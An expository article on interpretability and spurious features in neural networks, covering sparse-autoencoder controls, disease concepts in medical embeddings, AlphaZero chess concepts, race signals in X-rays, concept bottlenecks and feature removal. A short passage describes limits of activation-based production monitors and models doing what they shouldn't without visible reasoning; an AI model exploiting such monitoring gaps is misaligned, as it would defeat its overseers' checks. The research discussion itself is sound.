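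A designer who doesn't know about the tag might look only at pictures without it. For these pictures, three of the four attribution methods gave maps that were only weakly similar between faulty and sound networks (0.32 to 0.42). Adebayo and colleagues still count this as a failure to reveal the fault, which is reasonable because the difference doesn't indicate that a tag is the cause. Apicella and colleagues also found that maps can differ between equally accurate networks, so a difference alone doesn't show that a network is faulty.

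The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without an explanation, the median answer for a faulty network was 4. With any of the three kinds of explanation it was 3, so the explanations made people warier but did not lead them to reject the network. The median was 2 only among people who had been warned about possible spurious cues and saw TCAV results. The same group gave the sound network a 3, only one point higher.

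A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting even unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. But an explanation can differ measurably between faulty and sound networks without a person noticing the difference or understanding what it means. Designers also usually lack a network they know is sound for comparison. It is safer to use explanations to check whether a network relies on a named cue, on pictures that contain it, and to run the same check on a network trained without the cue.

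One can also look at where in the network an answer forms, without having to name the cue. Murali and colleagues, who tested networks on stacked pairs of pictures, measured prediction depth, the layer from which the activations already point to the network's final answer. They found that harmful shortcuts tend to be easy features that the early layers pick up early in training, so it can be a warning if many answers form in unusually early layers. But an intended feature can also be easy, and depth varies with the architecture. In the EEG audit, the three models encoded the same feature most strongly at different depths.

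### Untrained networks as a control

A tool for finding what a network has learned should give a different result for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that sparse autoencoders often fail this test by the usual measures. The researchers trained autoencoders on activations from Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and from copies of those models with random weights.

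To score each autoencoder, they had a language model describe 100 of its entries. For each entry, they then gave a language model the description and passages with certain words marked, and asked it which passages had the right words marked. In many settings, the scores for random models were close to those for trained ones, particularly among the larger models. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random code every time it appeared.

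This is probably because text has structure of its own, which random weights largely preserve. An entry that responds to a single word is easy to describe, even in a network that has never been trained. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different words. In trained models, entries in the later layers responded to a greater variety of words, whereas in random models they remained tied to one word or a few.

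The team's result means that a high average score for clear descriptions can't show what training contributed, though they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. A designer who finds an entry for "beach" in an image network should check whether an untrained copy has an equally good one.

The EEG audit lacks this control. Its shuffled and random targets show that the probes did more than fit noise, but they do not show that the models learned the features. A network with random weights also passes on much of its input, and Hermann and Lampinen decoded colour and shape from untrained image networks. Some of the 847 encoded features might therefore be decodable before training. This objection applies less to the erasure results, because they measure how erasing a feature affects a trained model's performance.

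### How far researchers trust these tools

The largest groups studying the insides of networks have become less ambitious about explaining them completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their Google DeepMind team had moved from reverse-engineering networks to problems on which they could measure progress. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 guide for lay readers, explains why confidence in the maps of features had fallen. Different teams obtained different maps of the same model, and features that had looked precise turned out to be vague. For instance, one that seemed to stand for God might also respond to any awe-inspiring text. The maps also generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies.

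Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully by breaking them down into parts that people can interpret. It now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Another is that investigators need to find out why a model did something it shouldn't have.

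Anthropic already runs production monitors based on methods that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

The designer of an image classifier has an easier task than someone monitoring a large language model, because the designer can often change the suspected cue in the input. If probing and erasure suggest that an X-ray network relies on which hospital an image came from, the designer can swap the hospitals' markers between images, as DeGrave and colleagues did, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

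## When the network finds better features than expected

A network that outperforms the designer's own features may have found something the designer didn't know, or it may rely on a shortcut that nobody has noticed. The two look alike at first because both involve an unfamiliar feature that improves accuracy. Either could explain the part of the EEG models' performance that the experts' measurements did not reproduce.

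Five checks help tell a discovery from a shortcut. The early ones need only data and a computer, so it makes sense to have experts examine only the features that pass them.

1. Does the feature replicate at other sites? The designer fixes the network and the definition of the feature, then tests both on data from elsewhere. This exposes accidents of the sample and cues that exist at only one hospital.
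2. Does it survive adjustment for confounders? A confounder is a third variable that affects both the feature and the outcome. Old age leaves traces on scans everywhere, so a stand-in for age would replicate at any hospital.
3. Does it add to the known features? If a model that already has the known features does no better with the new one, the network has probably rediscovered something.
4. Can people apply a description of it? Someone who has only the description should be able to find the feature in new examples.
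5. Is there a plausible mechanism? This is weak evidence on its own, since people can think of an explanation for almost any association afterwards. It is worth more if the explanation predicts something that nobody has yet measured.

None of the checks asks whether people already use the feature, because human-likeness as a standard would rule out most discoveries.

### Glyph's search for early signs of disease

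Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, looked for early signs of disease in the embeddings of three foundation models. An embedding is the list of numbers with which such a model summarises an input. One model summarised abdominal CT scans, another the radiologists' written reports and the third laboratory results. The data came from 41,628 patients. The team left the three models unchanged and worked on their embeddings in five steps:

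1. For each kind of data, a sparse autoencoder rewrote every embedding using at most 40 of 8,192 possible entries. Trained on patients at Stanford's main hospital, the three autoencoders yielded 4,285 features.
2. The team tested each feature against 141 diagnoses that first appeared in a patient's records one to four years after the scan.
3. They repeated the successful tests on three other groups of patients without retraining anything.
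4. They adjusted each association for possible confounders.
5. A language model described the features in words.

Testing every feature against every diagnosis took 604,185 tests, so the team divided the usual 5 per cent threshold by that number. They also kept only features linked to a higher risk. This left 4,463 associations involving 397 features, which they call concepts. As in the EEG audit, the tests treat every scan as independent, although the 20,391 scans came from only 14,652 patients.

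Most of the associations replicated in the two groups from the Stanford area, and just over half did at the Mayo Clinic.

| Group | Patients | Associations that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's main hospital, new patients | 3,667 | 69.3% |
| A community hospital | 17,224 | 74.3% |
| Mayo Clinic (scans and reports only) | 6,085 | 54.7% |

The community hospital probably did better than the original one because it supplied more patients, which makes a real association easier to confirm.

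### Comparison with published markers

To find out whether the concepts add to medical knowledge, Holland and colleagues had an AI agent search 342,647 papers for markers of 21 diagnoses. They could reconstruct 411 of these markers in their own data. For each diagnosis, they compared ten leading concepts with up to ten of the best published markers.

In patients not used for the selection, 64.8 per cent of the concepts' associations replicated, compared with 41.2 per cent for the published markers. The median odds ratio was 1.31 for the concepts and 1.16 for the markers. Here, an odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of a diagnosis change when the concept or marker rises by one standard deviation. For a patient with a 5 per cent risk, that rise would bring the risk to about 6.4 per cent with an odds ratio of 1.31 and about 5.8 per cent with one of 1.16.

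Adding the ten concepts to a model that already had the published markers raised the average AUC from 0.749 to 0.774. The team reports this as a gain of 3.34 per cent, relative to the starting value. The AUC rose from 0.673 to 0.706 for sepsis but did not improve for dementia.

About one scan in six came from the hospital where the team had found the concepts, so not all of these patients were from outside. Measuring odds ratios per standard deviation also makes rare findings look weak. A finding that triples the odds but occurs in only 2 per cent of patients has an odds ratio of about 1.17 on this scale. The lower median for published markers therefore doesn't mean they matter less to the patients who have them. Some of the published markers were also only approximations of the originals.

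The team removed concepts that mainly reflect treatment, such as one for pacemakers. This was sensible, because a pacemaker predicts heart trouble but a doctor learns nothing new from seeing one.

### Adjusting for other illnesses

A confounder can create an association. Suppose, for example, that 10 per cent of patients have cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. Of those with cirrhosis, half have fluid in the abdomen and 10 per cent later develop liver cancer. Of the other patients, 5 per cent have the fluid and 1 per cent develop the cancer. Suppose also that the fluid makes no difference to the risk within either group. Across all patients, those with fluid still develop cancer nearly four times as often as those without (5.7 per cent against 1.5 per cent), because more of them have cirrhosis.

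Holland and colleagues adjusted for such effects with the model

$$\operatorname{logit} P(Y=1 \mid T, W) = \theta T + r(W),$$

where $Y$ is the diagnosis, $T$ the strength of the concept, $W$ the set of confounders and $r$ a flexible function learned from the data. The method estimates $\theta$ from the part of $T$ that the confounders cannot predict, and $e^\theta$ is the adjusted odds ratio. The confounders were age, sex, race, body-mass index, alcohol use, smoking and up to ten other concepts associated with the same diagnosis.

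Only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8 per cent) survived in the original data. The concept for fluid in the abdomen lost 54 of its 68 associations, but a concept for cirrhosis with swollen veins kept its association with liver cancer in all four groups of patients, as a doctor would expect. This suggests that the adjustment can distinguish a general sign of illness from a more specific one. The odds ratios of 1.31 and 1.16 come from a much lighter adjustment, for age, sex and race only.

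Adjusting for a condition can also hide a real effect if the tested concept leads to the disease through that condition. To reduce this risk, the team did not adjust for any confounding concept whose correlation with the tested one was 0.35 or more. They chose this threshold by inspecting examples, and the results were sensitive to it.

### Putting a concept into words

To describe each concept, a language model compared 20 patients in whom the concept was strong with 20 in whom it was absent, and summed up the difference in a sentence. The team then gave the model that sentence and 40 new patients in random order, and asked it which ones had the concept. They accepted a description if at least 75 per cent of the answers were right. This is a fairly low bar, because with half the patients in each group it corresponds to a $\kappa$ of 0.5, whereas Wang, Xu and Yang required 0.70 for their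 text features.

By this standard, 88.6 per cent of the concepts from reports had a usable description, but only 52.5 per cent of those from scans. For the scans, the language model had to work from the radiologists' reports, so it could not describe a pattern that radiologists don't usually write down.

Radiologists easily recognised one such pattern. In scans where the concept was strong, they saw badly distended loops of bowel filled with fluid. The concept predicted sepsis, and there is a known mechanism, since a blocked bowel can let bacteria escape into the body. So the network had found a sign that radiologists can see but did not consistently record.

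Another concept, I87, is still unexplained. It was associated with 96 of the 141 diagnoses, from heart disease to infections, and 76 to 97 per cent of these associations replicated, depending on the group. After adjustment, 52 of the 96 remained. I87 often occurred in patients without a gallbladder, but this did not account for its associations. The team masked small cubes of the scans of 15 patients and found that the concept depended most on the liver and spleen, the veins around them and the first part of the small intestine.

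Holland and colleagues suggest that I87 may be an unrecognised sign of general disease risk. It could also be a shortcut that works at all their sites. For instance, the brightness of these veins depends on the delay between the injection of contrast dye and the scan, and that delay might differ between sicker and healthier patients. Comparing scans of the same patient at different delays would test that explanation.

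A description of a feature is most useful when a much simpler model can apply it. The company Goodfire studied how Pleiades, a foundation model for DNA, detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood, and concluded that the fragments' lengths matter. A simple model that used only fragment lengths had an AUC of 0.78. A mechanism is also plausible, because the fragments reflect how cells die and package their DNA, according to the trade publication GEN. But Goodfire describes its robustness check as a pilot study, so fragment length is promising but not yet established as a marker.

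### What an association leaves unproved

Glyph used the records of past patients and did not test any interventions, so its results cannot show that a concept causes a disease or that treating the concept would help. A risk score could accurately identify patients in danger without showing how to reduce that danger.

Trials and genetic studies have established that cholesterol contributes to heart disease, yet the concepts for abnormal cholesterol were not major predictors of heart disease in these patients. Holland and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the patients were taking statins, which lower cholesterol. A designer who relied on the associations alone would have dismissed a real cause.

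The records can be misleading in other ways too. Some patients probably had the disease at the time of the scan, but a doctor recorded the diagnosis only later. Two laboratory concepts reflected measurements from heart tracings. Doctors tend to order these tests when they suspect heart disease, so having a result may predict a diagnosis regardless of what the result is. The adjusted associations of these two concepts did not replicate consistently.

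### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

Intervening is much easier in chess, because anyone can play a suggested move and see what follows. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without human examples. It combines a network that suggests moves and evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

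They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position they took AlphaZero's chosen line of play and several worse lines from its search. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the activations that separates the good line from the bad ones. If $z_t^+$ stands for the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ for those of a worse line, the problem is

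$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \;\text{ for every } t \le T.$$

Minimising the sum of the absolute values pushes most entries of $v$ to zero, which keeps the concept simple. For plans to avoid something, the team reversed the inequality.

Many of these directions applied to only one position or represented ideas that players already knew, so the team filtered them twice. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions showing it. They trained this version on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could, which removed 27.1 per cent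 of the rest.

Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then solved puzzles that showed the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

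In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop, then retreated it when Black pushed a pawn to drive it away. The pawn move weakened the defence of Black's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the square AlphaZero would retreat it to. This player found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles on this concept, but found two in the four puzzles afterwards. Another concept, which involved gaining space rather than winning back lost material, was harder to teach. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on it before the lesson but missed the move in a later puzzle.

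The four players together attempted only 52 puzzles at each stage, 12 or 16 each, and went from 13 correct answers to 24. The fourth player's improvement amounts to a single puzzle. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in random positions. Such a group might have improved as much, either by learning AlphaZero's general style or because the later puzzles were easier. The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero did include this comparison, so it is better evidence that the concepts themselves can be taught.

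Schut and colleagues also tested whether AlphaZero uses directions of this kind. When they pushed its activations along the direction for a known strategic theme, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. This supports the method, but they did not report the same test for the new concepts.

The players learned the concepts from examples, so no one had to put them into words. The mechanism is also unusually easy to check, because a player can follow the moves and see why a weakened king matters. The team suggests that AlphaZero finds such plans because it never learned human rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early.

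### Knee pain that the usual grade misses

Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which comes from decades-old studies of white British patients. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside it that the grade doesn't measure.

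In 2021, American researchers tested the second explanation by training a network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient reported. They also trained it to predict 19 features that radiologists look for, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*. They needed patients' reported pain as a label because training a network only to reproduce the radiologists' grades would not have taught it what the grades leave out.

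The researchers trained the network on 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others. To measure the racial gap in pain, they fitted

$$\text{pain} = a + b \cdot \text{group} + c \cdot \text{severity},$$

where $b$ is the difference between Black and other patients whose knees are equally severe by the chosen measure. If a measure of severity captures the cause of the extra pain, $b$ shrinks.

| Measure of severity | Remaining gap, in points on the pain scale | Share of the gap explained |
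|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 | 43% |

The network also explained more of the gap between poorer and richer patients (32 per cent against 16 per cent) and between patients with and without a college degree (30 per cent against 8 per cent).

There is good evidence that the network adds to the known features. The radiologists' grade and other standard image features together accounted for only 73 per cent of the variation in its predictions. When the researchers reduced the predictions to five levels, they were still better than the grade, so the advantage did not come from a finer scale. But neither the network nor the grade predicts an individual's pain well, with $R^2$ values of 0.16 and 0.10 respectively.

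The researchers found no sign that the network relied on body weight, image artefacts or a cue from one recruitment site. But all the patients came from one American research project, so the result still needs to be replicated in an independent population.

Nobody knows what the network detects in the knee. The radiologist Judy Gichoya, who was planning a larger study, told Wired it might be something radiologists do see "but in the wrong way", according to Health Imaging's *AI sees pain points in x-rays radiologists can’t, particularly in Black patients*. Without a description, a surgeon can't check the finding on a particular X-ray. The researchers estimated that using the network's score instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery from 11 to 22 per cent. They call this analysis speculative, and they had no data on whether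 these patients would benefit.

A network could also reduce the gap without finding any damage, by recognising that a patient is Black and predicting more pain. The researchers answer that the network's score predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group. This shows that the network learned more than race, though race may still have contributed to its predictions.

In another, more informative experiment, a network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, or about a fifth of the gap. That fifth can't come from a learned link between being Black and being in pain. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples explained, on average, 4.9 times as much as the grade. The difference could come from kinds of damage more common in Black patients, from recognising race, or from both.

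### Race in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98. This would have surprised most radiologists, who tend to believe that recognising race from an X-ray is nearly impossible. The networks also did well on chest CT scans and, to a lesser extent, on mammograms.

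The team then checked whether other differences between the groups could explain the result. They measured how well each difference predicted race without the image.

| Information | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | up to 0.65 |

None of these works nearly as well as the images. But disease may matter more than the table implies. When the team trained a network on data in which the groups had the same distribution of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75, which is still far better than guessing.

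The researchers could not trace the signal to any particular part of the image. Removing the brightest areas, including much of the bone, hardly affected the networks' performance. In most cases, a ninth of the image was enough for almost the same accuracy. The networks even worked on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

The signal may not exist in every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. Their predictions of age and sex remained accurate at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The experiments suggested that the networks inferred race from confounders that differ between racial groups. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found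 that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

The information about race in X-rays is unwelcome because a diagnostic network could use it to treat groups differently. Earlier research had found that such networks wrongly classify Black patients as healthy more often than white patients. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the two are connected, but their experiments do not show this. They trained networks specifically to recognise race and did not test whether a diagnostic network uses that information, for example by erasing it from the network's activations and checking whether the diagnoses change.

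Removing information about race from the images seems infeasible, since it survives blurring, noise and cropping. The team instead recommends comparing a network's performance across racial groups and designing it to produce equal outcomes. The comparison requires hospitals to record patients' race.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Other sites | Confounders | Adds to known features | Description | Mechanism |
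|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distended bowel (Glyph) | Passes | Passes for sepsis | Yes, to the written reports | Passes, after radiologists looked | Known |
| I87 (Glyph) | Passes | Passes for about half its associations | Probably | Fails | Unknown |
| AlphaZero's concepts | Pass on new positions | Controlled for the program, not for people | Probably | Taught by example | Open to checking move by move |
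| Knee pain | Not yet tested | Mostly passes | Passes | Fails | Plausible only in outline |
| Race in X-rays | Passes | Mostly passes | Passes | Fails | Unknown |

The knee score and the race signal have similar entries, yet a designer might welcome one and forbid the other. The checks test whether a signal is real and new, but whether a system should use it depends on the requirements for the task. A hospital might use the knee score to choose patients for a second examination before anyone can describe what the network detects, because a mistake there would do little harm. It would be reasonable to demand a description and a trial before using the score to choose patients for surgery. A ban on using race in diagnosis would still apply even if someone discovered exactly how the networks detect it.

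## Imposing the designer's features and what it costs

After judging a network, a designer can accept it, restrict its use, change its training data or force it to use other features. Accepting the network makes sense if it meets its written requirements. Restricting its use may be enough if it meets them only in conditions the designer can recognise in advance. For example, a network that relies on the type of scanner can stay in service at familiar clinics if the software rejects scans from all others. Changing the data is the usual fix for overfitting, and also for a shortcut if the designer can find or make examples where the shortcut fails.

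The designer has to impose a choice of features when nobody can get such examples, or when the requirements forbid a feature however well it predicts. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed.

### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two steps. One part of the network, $g$, turns the input $x$ into scores for concepts that the designer has named, such as "bone spur". Another part, $f$, sees only those scores and predicts the label, so the output is $f(g(x))$. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, converted ordinary networks by giving one layer exactly one unit per concept and training those units to match human annotations. They trained the two parts in three ways:

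- Independent training teaches $f$ with the true concepts and $g$ separately.
- Sequential training teaches $g$ first and then teaches $f$ with the scores that $g$ produces.
- Joint training teaches both at once by minimising the label error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error.

They tested the models on grading arthritis in knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use, and on recognising 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. They also pasted birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species had its own type of background in training and a different one in the test. The knee error is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

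| Training | Knee error | Birds misclassified | Birds misclassified, backgrounds changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knees, probably because radiologists use much the same concepts to work out the grade. It lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points on ordinary bird pictures but raised it by 13 to 15 points when the backgrounds changed. Users can also correct a concept. When the team replaced two of the ten knee concepts with the radiologist's own readings, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model that gave the concepts too little weight in training, corrections made the grades slightly worse.

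A later audit of the bird benchmark suggests that many of these models don't impose the named concepts at all. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers on the human annotations of each picture, without the picture itself. The best classifier was right 37.5 per cent of the time, whereas widely used bottleneck models exceed 70 per cent.

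The labels are part of the explanation. Koh and colleagues had reduced noise by giving every bird of a species the same attributes, which agree with the annotations of individual pictures only about 82 per cent of the time. A network can therefore match every concept label by recognising the species and outputting its attributes, including the colour of legs that are out of sight. When Saralajew and colleagues made each concept score depend on a small patch of the picture, the accuracy of a classifier using the scores fell from 72 to 43 per cent. Even then, scores for the body, wings and tail often depended on the head.

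The 37.5 per cent figure is not a strict ceiling, because only one person annotated each picture and a network may detect gradations that a yes-or-no answer loses. Still, much of the accuracy seems to come from information that the concept names don't describe. The same problem appears when machines annotate the concepts. According to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), bottlenecks trained on random words still do far better than chance.

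Even a bottleneck that worked as intended would limit what a model could discover. The network that predicted knee pain found something that radiologists' grades miss, and a model strictly limited to the radiologists' ten concepts could not have found it. Bottlenecks are therefore better suited to tasks in which the concepts define the right answer than to tasks in which the designer hopes to learn something new.

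### Deleting features by hand

A person can also look through the features a network has learned and delete the bad ones, instead of naming the good ones in advance. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this with a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

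1. Sparse autoencoders split the activations of each layer into features.
2. For each feature, the team estimated how much the classifier's output would change if they set that feature to zero. The features with large effects form the circuit, which here had 67 of them.
3. A person read the passages that activated each feature most strongly, and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession.
4. The team set those 55 to zero.
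5. As an optional last step, they trained the edited classifier again on the same biased data.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. If $P$ is the percentage of answers that match the profession and $G$ the percentage that match the gender, accuracy is $P + G - 50$ on aligned biographies (male professors and female nurses) and $P - G + 50$ on conflicting ones. The last two columns below come from these formulas.

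| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Aligned | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 55 features deleted | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Deleted, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Deletion with retraining lowered accuracy by about 4 points on aligned biographies and raised it by almost 67 on conflicting ones. It therefore raises average accuracy when more than about 6 per cent of the biographies the classifier is used on conflict. The person also chose well which features to delete. Deleting instead the 55 features most responsible for the classifier's accuracy on gender, which the team could identify only with gender labels, gave the same accuracy on profession.

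Training on balanced data worked as well as the whole procedure (last row of the table). A designer who can collect biographies of female professors and male nurses can therefore train on those instead. The procedure is for cases where such data don't exist.

It also had favourable conditions here, because the researchers had planted the cue themselves and words such as "she" are easy to recognise. The autoencoders did not reproduce 1 to 15 per cent of the variation in the activations, and a subtler cue could survive there. Features whose names don't fit are a known weakness of these autoencoders, and a person might misjudge them.

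Bottleneck models allow a similar repair. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), an expert removes unwanted concepts and the model then retrains to match the expert's preferences. The paper argues that automatically discovered concepts make shortcuts easier to spot, because the shortcuts appear by name in the list of concepts.

### Penalising features during training

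A person can read through 67 features, but a large autoencoder has tens of thousands. In *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to read them instead. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on one layer of Mistral-7B, a language model, and adapted it to each task. GPT-4o-mini then summarised the passages that activated each feature and followed written guidelines to rate the feature's relevance. They treated a feature with a clear meaning as unintended unless its rating was a plain "yes".

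They subtracted these features from the activations and trained a classifier with weights $\theta$ on what was left, minimising

$$\text{classification error} + \beta \sum_{c} \lvert \theta \cdot w_c \rvert ,$$

where $w_c$ is the direction of unintended feature $c$. The second term penalises a classifier whose weights point along such a direction. This is necessary because a classifier can often infer a deleted feature from others, as it can with gender.

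The three tasks were detecting toxic requests to a chatbot, predicting which of two replies people prefer (reward modelling), and telling pneumonia from a milder respiratory infection in conversations between patients and doctors. The scores are F1 scores, which are lowered by both missed cases and false alarms.

| Method | Toxic requests | Reward modelling | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 41.0 | 69.0 | 63.2 |
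| Best general remedy for overfitting | 44.8 | 71.5 | 65.2 |
| Features deleted, no penalty | 40.8 | 67.5 | 64.1 |
| Features deleted, with penalty | 50.4 | 72.4 | 68.2 |

Deletion alone barely helped Wu and colleagues, although it produced most of the improvement for Marks and colleagues. Marks and colleagues deleted features throughout the network, whereas Wu and colleagues deleted them at a single layer and then trained a new classifier, which could pick up the traces that remained. That may explain the difference.

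The gain on toxic requests is the most convincing, because the test requests came from a different source than the training data. In reward modelling, a general remedy that ignores meaning achieved over 70 per cent of the improvement. The diagnosis scores varied by about 6 points between runs, more than the gain. Penalising an equal number of randomly chosen features would be a useful control, because almost any restriction on a classifier can reduce overfitting.

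The toxicity detector was not ready for use either. It classified 75.6 per cent of requests correctly. Only 7.3 per cent of the requests were toxic, so a program that labelled every request harmless would detect no toxic requests but still be right on 92.7 per cent.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, intervenes earlier, during the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. The designer first finds directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts, then erases them during fine-tuning, much as the EEG audit erased features from finished networks. The model must learn the task without those directions, so the designer can act before an unwanted behavior forms. As with the other methods, if a direction represents the wrong concept, or only part of the right one, the model could still learn the behavior using other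 directions.

*Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* reports that methods for reducing a network's reliance on spurious features do not stop it from memorising them, and that the affected groups remain more exposed to privacy attacks. If the designer objects to a feature because it is confidential, it has to be removed from the training data.

### When removal lowers accuracy

Removing a bad feature can also make a network worse. Khani and Liang (2020) proved this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* for a case in which removal looks harmless because the core features determine the target exactly. The spurious feature $s$ can be calculated from the core features, so $s$ adds no information.

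Suppose the target is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares.

Without $s$, the model gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and $z_2$ a weight of 0, which makes the sum of squares 4. With $s$, it can give $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each, which fits equally well with a sum of only 2. Its prediction is then

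$$z_1 + s = z_1 + (z_1 + \alpha z_2) = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2 .$$

The training example contains no information about $z_2$, so the weight each model gives it is in effect arbitrary. The model without $s$ gives it a weight of 0, the one with $s$ gives it $\alpha$, and the true weight is 2. Removing $s$ therefore increases the error whenever $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4.

With a third core feature, the same removal can help some people and harm others. Let $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$ and $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$, and again train on one example with $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = z_3 = 0$. The model with $s$ predicts $2z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$, and the model without it predicts $2z_1$.

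| Test example $(z_1, z_2, z_3)$ | True value | With $s$ | Without $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Removal hurts a group whose members differ mainly in $z_2$ and helps one whose members differ mainly in $z_3$. (The paper's wording swaps these two groups, but its numbers give this result.) Khani and Liang also proved that balancing the data, so that $s$ and $y$ are unrelated, does not guarantee that removal will help.

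They found the same pattern in a small network trained on 1,000 CelebA photographs to recognise lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature.

| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with earrings feature | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

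Whether this removal is worthwhile depends on the requirement, since it lowers average performance by one point but raises performance for the worst-served group by nearly 26. The removal is also mild. According to an article for the Stanford AI Lab, the network received the earrings as a separate yes-or-no input alongside the picture, so leaving out that input didn't hide the earrings in the photographs.

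Removing one cue can also increase reliance on another. When the team removed hair colour but kept the earrings input, accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0 to 33.3 per cent.

Much of the loss in average accuracy was avoidable. The team used the network with the earrings input to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a network without that input on these and the original 1,000. The new network was 83.2 per cent accurate on average and 58.7 per cent accurate for people wearing only earrings. In another experiment, the loss from removing a feature shrank as the amount of labelled data grew.

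The Stanford AI Lab article distinguishes this problem from two other reasons why removal can lower accuracy. The intended features may be too noisy to support accurate predictions on their own, as in blurred pictures, in which case the designer needs better measurements. Or the removal may have damaged the intended features, in which case the designer needs a more precise removal method. A designer who sees accuracy fall should find out why before giving up on the removal.

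### Using an unreliable feature safely

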